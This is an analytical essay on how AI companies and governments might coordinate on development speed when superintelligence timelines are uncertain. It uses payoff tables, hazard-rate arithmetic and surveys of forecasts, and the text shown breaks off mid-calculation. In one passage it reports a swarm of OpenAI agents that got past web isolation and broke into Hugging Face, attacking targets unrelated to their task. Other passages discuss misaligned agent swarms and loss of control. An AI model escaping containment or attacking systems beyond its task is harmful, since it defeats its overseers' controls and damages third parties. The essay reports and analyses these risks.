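# Coordinating AI developers and governments when no one knows when superintelligence will arrive

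## Who has to coordinate, and over what?

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Governments regulate these companies, buy from them and increasingly compete with one another through them. Companies and governments must each choose how fast to go and how much care to take without knowing when the technology will arrive, and those choices affect everyone. Coordination here means any arrangement through which they adjust their choices to one another, from an informal understanding between two firms to a treaty.

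### The technologies

The term *transformative AI* describes AI by its effect on society. It comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, he added more detailed tests, any one of which is sufficient. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or wages in 2016. An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would also qualify if it drove the transition itself. A system could therefore be transformative while lacking many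 human abilities. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do, but definitions vary enough to change the answer to whether it already exists. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores systems from 0% to 100% on adapted human tests. It scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, and neither passed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the pattern in such results as "jagged", meaning strong on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 study by Abraham,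 Kavner and Moon from the RAND Corporation think tank, uses AGI to mean AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the well-educated adult as a yardstick, arguing that human cognition is not general either. Two governments that promised to act "when AGI arrives" could therefore sincerely disagree about whether it had arrived.

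The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined *superintelligence* as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive domain. American officials now use the word differently. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the heads of several technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026, and that President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "SI" or "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The accord covers the models that companies are building today, and its title does not mean that anyone has built superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

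Writers on the subject treat the arrival of superintelligence as a single event that affects everyone. Abraham and colleagues model AGI as arriving once and ending the race, and in their model a reckless winner inflicts the same catastrophic loss on its rival as on itself. The arrival could also be abrupt. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes how early superintelligent systems might quickly build better ones, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. No single actor can prevent it, because the world has "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", as Anthropic's chief executive put it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A company that stops may change who builds superintelligence first and how carefully, but the others carry on.

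### The actors and their options

The leading US companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's AI venture, have the most direct control. Each decides when to start training a model, how long to test it, whether to sell it, and whether to use it to build its successor. Anthropic has acted alone in committing to an experimental 14-day wait before a new model may help with AI research, and to a six-week delay of one pretraining run, the long first stage of training. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if kept up throughout the period of fastest progress. The delayed run would push back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These estimates come from a forecasting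 model and are uncertain, but they suggest that measures on this scale do little by themselves.

Companies can also ask for rules that bind their competitors, and in 2026 they did. On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Around the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took this as an admission that the builders trust neither themselves nor each other in an open race. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested instead that established firms want rules that keep newcomers out. The motive can't be inferred from the request itself, because a company that would lose by slowing alone, but not if everyone slowed,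 has reason to ask for a common rule whether it fears the technology or only its rivals.

Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face the same choices but trail their American competitors, and the size of the US lead limits what American restraint can achieve. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, so some agreement with China is probably unavoidable. Amodei also wants talks with China, but he would keep export controls and opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

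Some developers, in China and elsewhere, publish open-weight models, which means they release the numerical parameters of a trained system so that anyone with enough computing power can run or modify it. Their most important decision is whether to publish, because they can't take the files back afterwards.

The US government has resources that no company can match. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in defence against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, secure computing facilities, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. So far, though, the government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. The June 2026 executive order examined in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* lets companies give officials access to a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability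 reached so far, for thirty days before its release. The September accord is also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Its signatories recommended internal controls, a dedicated safety team, outside auditors and an independent board committee.

China's government can direct or restrain its own developers and can negotiate with Washington. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Other states can set conditions for selling AI in their markets, as the European Union did with its AI Act of 2024. They can also make developers pay for damage their AI causes. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told the American laboratories to slow down on their own if they wished, and argued for disciplining AI through product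 liability, without a system of government approval. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Europe had already chosen liability, with rules that start on 9 December 2026.

Nvidia and other chip suppliers influence who can train a large model, within the limits of export law. Because they sell to every side in a race, they have less reason than anyone to want the race to slow down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the September accord, but he and Amodei have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

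Employees are few and hard to replace, and they can refuse work, resign or speak together. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked for tools to slow the whole frontier. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) traced the September push for reform to the resignation of one Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, which Sacks suggested was "orchestrated". Employees can also apply pressure privately. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies take much more interest in the practice.

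### What they could agree on

Speed is the most contested subject. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed *pacing*, which means holding the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can keep up with, while training continues. A *pause* halts capability development while other work, such as safety research, continues. Lifland favours a pause as early as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious.

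Safety research suffers when developers race, meaning they go at full speed or cut precautions to go faster. Bostrom and colleagues expect racing developers to spend less on safety research, accept fewer delays for installing and testing controls, and avoid control methods that use a lot of computing power or make a system perform worse. Sharing the results of safety research should be easier than agreeing on speed, because a developer that publishes a safety technique is also safer if a rival adopts it.

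Developers could also agree on release, such as how long outsiders may test a model before the public gets it. They could agree on security too, which includes preventing theft and containing models. A company gains little by holding back a model that someone else then steals, and one developer's failure to contain its models can harm other companies. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents got past a mechanism meant to isolate them from the web and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task.

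Coordination depends on information about progress, because each party has to see what the others are doing to know whether they are keeping their word. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company with access close to an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic could do this alone. Setting common limits on how fast companies in democratic countries develop AI would be harder, and Amodei says some forms would need government support because of legal obstacles. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back. A worldwide arrangement would require governments to check on each other.

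### Payoffs and equilibria

Game theory describes a situation like this by the players, the choices open to each, and the *payoff* each player gets from every combination of choices, a number for how good the result is for that player. Abraham and colleagues built a version small enough to work through by hand. Two countries each choose a careful programme or a fast one that diverts resources from reducing risk, without first seeing the other's choice. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first.

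The study uses letters for the quantities, but invented numbers are easier to follow. Suppose arriving first is worth 12 and arriving second is worth 4, because the loser still gets to use the technology. At equal speeds, each country has an even chance of winning. A country that goes fast alone wins three times in four. If either goes fast, the added danger lowers what both can expect by the same amount. Two careful countries can each expect 8 (0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4). A country that goes fast alone can expect 10 (0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4) minus the loss from the added danger, and its careful rival can expect 6 minus the same loss.

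| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoffs (1, 2) if the shared cost is 1 | Payoffs (1, 2) if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Fast | Careful | 9, 5 | 7, 3 |
| Careful | Fast | 5, 9 | 3, 7 |
| Fast | Fast | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |

With a shared cost of 1, each country does better by going fast, whatever the other does. It gets 9 instead of 8 against a careful rival and 7 instead of 5 against a fast one. So both go fast and get 7, although both would get 8 if both were careful. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950 and Albert Tucker later named. In the standard story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both betrayed. When both countries go fast, they are in the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a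 combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

If the shared cost rises to 3 and nothing else changes, care becomes the best reply to care (8 against 7), while speed remains the best reply to speed (5 against 3). The game now has two Nash equilibria and is a *coordination game*, also known as a trust or assurance game. Both countries prefer the careful equilibrium, but neither will choose care if it expects the other to go fast. The game changes type when the shared cost passes 2, which is what a country gains by going fast alone, before subtracting that cost. Going fast alone raises its chance of arriving first by 25 percentage points, and arriving first is worth 8 more than arriving second. In the study's notation, A and B are the values of arriving first and second, x is a careful country's chance of beating a fast one, and c is the shared cost.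 The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c and a coordination game when (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone doesn't change anyone's best choice, so an agreement needs penalties or something else that alters the payoffs. In the coordination game, each side only needs good reason to believe the other is being careful. Nobody has measured what each side stands to gain or lose in the real race, and people disagree about which game it is.

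### An event without a date

The table does not include time. The usual way to add it is with a *hazard rate*, h, which is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI has the same chance of arriving and ending the game each time.

If an event that hasn't happened yet has the same probability h of happening in each period (a constant hazard rate), the average wait for it is 1/h periods. Let W be the average wait. One period always passes, and with probability 1 − h the event still hasn't happened, in which case the average remaining wait is again W. So W = 1 + (1 − h)W, which gives W = 1/h.

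If superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in any year that it still hasn't arrived, the average wait is ten years. But the chance that it arrives within two years is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and the chance passes one half by the end of the seventh year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after twenty years is 12%. Someone who prepares for year ten because it is the average will quite likely be ready too late or too early. Waiting doesn't help, because after five uneventful years the average wait is still ten more.

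Even a small annual chance of transformative AI can matter. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more, which he thought was high enough to make AI a major priority. If the annual chance is constant, 10% over twenty years works out to about 0.5% a year, with an average wait of some 190 years.

Abraham and colleagues assume a constant hazard rate for convenience, but they acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates, and forecasters disagree widely about its true value. Their model also assumes that going fast affects who wins but not when superintelligence arrives, whereas people who want to slow down hope to lower the hazard rate.

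A developer or government that holds back loses revenue or falls behind its rivals right away. The benefit depends on whether the others hold back too, and no developer or government can observe all the others. It also can't tell its shareholders or voters how long the sacrifice will last, because if superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it might arrive in two years or twenty.

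## How uncertain is the arrival date, and whose forecast counts?

As of late 2026, forecasts of when AI will be able to match people at most intellectual work range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and many are also predicting different events.

### The forecasts

Laboratory leaders expect AGI soon. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity.

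Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* gave his earlier estimate for 2028, and in late November 2026 Digg reported that he had provisionally raised it to 65%. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The Einstein Test fits Legg's full AGI, which would arrive in the early 2030s by his estimates, so he and Hassabis agree less than they seem to.

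Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the term "Powerful AI", which he describes as a country of geniuses in a datacentre. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Powerful AI is likely if scaling laws (the regular gains in ability from more computing power) hold for another year or two.

Several outside forecasters shortened their timelines in November, after the evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The pace estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic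 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The AI Futures Project nevertheless treated the finding as its biggest reason to revise its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the project's forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that the second, AI better than top experts at virtually every task, will arrive before 2028.

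Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He gave this estimate as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Patel's own view changed over three months. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it is only a possibility.

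On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the community's median forecast in mid-2026 was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for a "general" one. The range for the second forecast was March 2028 to October 2036.

Other informed people expect a much longer wait. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. On the same assumption, the median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, was 2047. People often quote such conditional dates as if they were unconditional.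 Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, so their even-odds date is later than 2050.

### Same word, different event

The panel's forecast of 2050 and Hassabis's of two to three years are about different events. The panel counts a commercial system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists were predicting when most of their group would agree that such a system existed. A laboratory could have a system that does nearly all its research long before anyone sells one that meets this standard in law, medicine and management.

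Forecasts change with the wording of the question, even when the events described are almost the same. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people) and "full automation of labor" (machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a considered view of the technology wouldn't put the two almost seventy years apart.

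Forecasters also disagree about what follows from a milestone. Williams (2026) separates three claims in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*: that AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Someone can accept the first and doubt the third, since factories, laws and habits change more slowly than software. Forecasters may also use a single year to mean either the most likely date or the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

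Some disagreement remains even when forecasters consider the same event. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed a feedback loop that makes AI more competent than any human expert within about three years. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50%, and Erdil put it at 10–20%. They differ over whether better AI can keep finding improvements with a fixed stock of computing power and little new data. If it can, years of progress could happen in months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident that it can.

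Forecasts of faster progress have mostly been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. What the leaders expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

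AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the companies a worse record. Of five prominent predictions that had come due by September 2026, only one came true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 was one of the misses. Yet by June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, so a prediction can miss its deadline and still be closer than the sceptics' view. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a small sample, and Todd mostly scored benchmarks and revenue. Neither record tests anyone's ability to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

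### Warning, rivals and danger

Even a reliable arrival date would leave three other things unknown, and people often run them together with the date.

The warning period runs from a recognisable sign to the arrival of superintelligence. Metaculus forecasters expect about 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence, with a range from 8 months to almost 10 years. Christiano's scenario allows less than one year from now. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, so even 28 months could be too short for a law written after the warning sign. Early arrival and short warning also tend to go together, because AI that speeds up AI research would cause both. The useful part of the warning may end before superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date of a capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

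No rival can work out its lead from its own timeline, and how close the others are depends on what one measures. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But a public index leaves out unreleased models and does not measure how much computing power a country could devote to a final push. Theft could also erase a lead suddenly. Christiano wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal the superintelligence midway through its development.

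Danger may begin well before AGI. In September Amodei warned that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a swarm would not need to match a scientist or a manager. Even with unusual access, it is hard to tell when models have become dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who has no idea where the edge is. He concludes that the driver should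 stop, because slowing down somewhat doesn't reveal the edge.

These unknowns need different remedies. Better security protects a lead without changing the arrival date. Better testing may reveal danger sooner. A slowdown may provide more time, but how much is needed would remain unknown.

### What people learn by waiting

Nobody knows superintelligence's hazard rate, the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, so we can learn about the rate from each year that passes without it. If the rate were known and constant, an uneventful year wouldn't change the forecast for the next one.

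Suppose a government gives equal weight to two views. On the fast view, superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving each year until it arrives. On the slow view, the chance is 5%. The government's estimate for the coming year is the average, 27.5%. Now suppose two years pass without arrival. The probability of that was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the fast view and 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 on the slow view. Because the views started with equal weight, the new weight on the fast view is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.9025), or about 22%. The government's estimate for the next year is then 0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5%, or about 15%.

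| Years without arrival | Weight on the fast view | Chance of arrival in the next year | Average remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27.5% | 11 years |
| 1 | 34% | 21% | 14 years |
| 2 | 22% | 15% | 16 years |
| 5 | 4% | 7% | 19 years |

The expected wait gets longer as quiet years pass, so a government can reasonably relax after a few false alarms. But the government also sees what AI can do in the meantime. Suppose that during those two years AI begins to speed up its own development, and that such progress is four times as likely on the fast view as on the slow one. The weight on the fast view then rises from 22% to 53%, and the chance of arrival in the next year rises from 15% to 29%, slightly above its level before the two quiet years. In this example, visible progress outweighs two quiet years if it is more than about 3.6 times as likely on the fast view as on the slow one.

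The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder arrives when a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo changed his forecast because new models were completing longer tasks sooner than he had expected. One of them also impressed him enough that he lowered the length of the tasks he thought AI must be able to complete for full automation, from three years of a person's work to one. After the METR report in November, the project estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in the project's most aggressive model.

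Real forecasters don't hold a constant hazard rate either. Someone who always expected superintelligence in 2027 gave it very little chance of arriving in 2025, so its absence that year is hardly evidence against their forecast. Progress is also becoming harder to interpret. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite length does. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Two governments can therefore watch the same progress and disagree more than before about when superintelligence will arrive.

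### Whose beliefs matter

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive can affect the incentive to cooperate only by influencing the people who set budgets, start training runs and write export rules. An expert panel's median forecast may be better calibrated than a chief executive's hunch and still have no effect if none of these people act on it.

Executives at the leading American companies say they expect powerful AI within a few years, and they spend accordingly. The evidence that Washington shares their timelines is mixed. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan is titled *Winning the Race*, but most of its measures concern infrastructure, adoption and exports, which would also make sense on a long timeline. The government has settled for voluntary, thirty-day access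 to new models, which it would have little reason to do if it were convinced that superintelligence was a year away. Amodei wrote in June that he had struggled to persuade most policymakers that AI needed more than a hands-off approach. Metaculus forecasters give only an 11% chance that the group that builds the first AGI will be part of a government project.

Beijing's published policy also looks more like industrial planning than a race to superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets, calling for AI devices and agents to be used in more than 70% of their intended applications by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, name AGI as their goal. But published plans are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe, and these predate the acceleration of mid-2026. Export controls and chip subsidies are weak evidence too, since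 a state would want both for ordinary economic and military rivalry.

Public statements need the same caution, because people gain from announcing particular dates. A short timeline can attract investors and recruits, and make a company's product seem momentous. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that Anthropic issued its June warning days after confidentially filing to go public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the warning was "a genuine call to slow down". A long timeline can also help a company avoid regulation, an official avoid blame for inaction, or a developer persuade its rivals to relax.

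You can't tell from people's behaviour whether they believe their own forecasts, since even a chief executive who expects superintelligence next year may keep building rather than fall behind. Outside evaluators help more, provided the company lets them publish what they find.

### Can talk of a race create one?

Beliefs about a rival can be self-fulfilling. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it discourages deliberation and may start a race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was only a weak case that China was sprinting toward superintelligence, and that Americans who acted on it could provoke China into doing so.

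The coordination game from the previous section, with a shared cost of 3, shows how this could happen. If a country thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, care is worth 8p + 3(1 − p) on average and speed is worth 7p + 5(1 − p). Care is better only when p is above two-thirds. A speech that lowers a government's confidence in its rival from 70% to 60% therefore changes its best choice from care to speed, even if the rival fully intended to be careful. Once the government speeds up, the rival has good reason to do the same, which makes the speech's prediction appear correct.

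If speed is the best choice whatever the rival does, as it was with a shared cost of 1, the mechanism fails and gentler language alone changes nothing. Defenders of the race framing also argue that American companies compete hard with each other and would do so even if China had no AI industry. They add that Kimi's score shows Chinese developers are close, whatever Beijing intends. And they point out that a government that treats AI as an industrial tool today could change its mind within weeks of seeing a Superhuman AI Researcher, so its current position offers limited reassurance.

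These replies justify preparing for a race, but not seeking an overwhelming lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But it asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would respond if the United States came close to the dominance that Amodei wants. It also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that whoever builds it first will control it. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree widely about dates, but they agree that if making superintelligence go well requires a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China now.

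## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who want the United States to race often argue that it has no real choice. President Trump's version of the argument is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because *breakout*, a secret or sudden return to development, would be too easy and too tempting. In 2026 the writer Hunter Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence and firing it are "the same action", so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

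Those who call the race a prisoner's dilemma assume that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, and that the loser is ruined or at the winner's mercy. They accept that the winner might lose control of its AI, but consider that danger smaller than the prize. On these assumptions, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

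The speed at which companies are building AI doesn't show that the argument for racing is right. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag in wooden horses before their enemies do. Each horse might hold treasure or enemy agents, so seeing other cities pull in horses is a poor reason to pull in one's own.

### Would winning be decisive?

Bostrom uses *decisive strategic advantage* to mean a technological lead big enough to allow complete world domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that reaching AGI first would be enough to gain one. They picture AI development as a series of numbered capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the winner would need to be many levels ahead.

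Long leads are hard to keep. Catching up usually costs less than pushing the frontier forward, partly because a follower can train its model on the leader's outputs. A follower can also steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the most determined state hackers. A desperate rival could sabotage or bomb a data centre. Turning a better model into weapons also takes factories and time.

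But an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that an explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country has the advantage. That lowers the value of an explosion to the leader, but it doesn't show that the lead would be small. They accept that their case is inconclusive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that experts also disagree about whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. Some fear that it could find and destroy hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence.

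Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs one step at a time. The table shows what one country receives in each situation.

| Step | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than that | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning is less decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
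| Cooperation reduces the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They stress that only the order of the numbers matters. In the third row, a country does equally well whether or not it races against a careful rival, but it does better by racing against a rival that races, so racing is still the safer choice. Only the last row is a coordination game, though raising the value of mutual restraint to 5 would make the first row one too. Their conclusion depends more on what countries would gain by cooperating than on whether winning is decisive.

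### What if it is decisive?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these same assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

A nuclear-armed rival that expected to end up at America's mercy would have good reason to attack the American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this risk in three ways, but none is reassuring. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States has no need to race them. It might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely because the project needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

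Even a country that escaped war could lose control of the AI it built. An AI able to overpower every other army could also overpower its own country's army. It would have to improve very fast to outpace all rivals, which would leave little time to develop controls. If the controls worked, the few people in charge of the AI would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think this could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

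Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, another name for a coordination game. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. In the game from the first section, with a shared cost of 3, the threshold was two-thirds. With payoffs like Katzke and Futerman's, even quite unreliable verification could sustain an agreement.

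The 11% depends on the 10, though, which Katzke and Futerman chose to illustrate their view that a race would be disastrous. Another of their examples shows how a government could accept the danger and still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will build. An agreement would change their minds only if it brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

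Governments may also be less informed than the argument requires. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make a preventive attack less likely, but it would also remove much of the fear that is supposed to restrain both sides.

### How large must the danger be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, offers a way to calculate this. It assigns a payoff of 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, V to a country that wins with a controllable superintelligence, and −V to a country that loses to one. The winner loses control with probability d, in which case both countries get −D. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

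A country that races alone can expect (1 − d)V − dD. If it also holds back, it gets 0. Racing alone is therefore worthwhile only if (1 − d)V > dD, which is true when d < V/(V + D).

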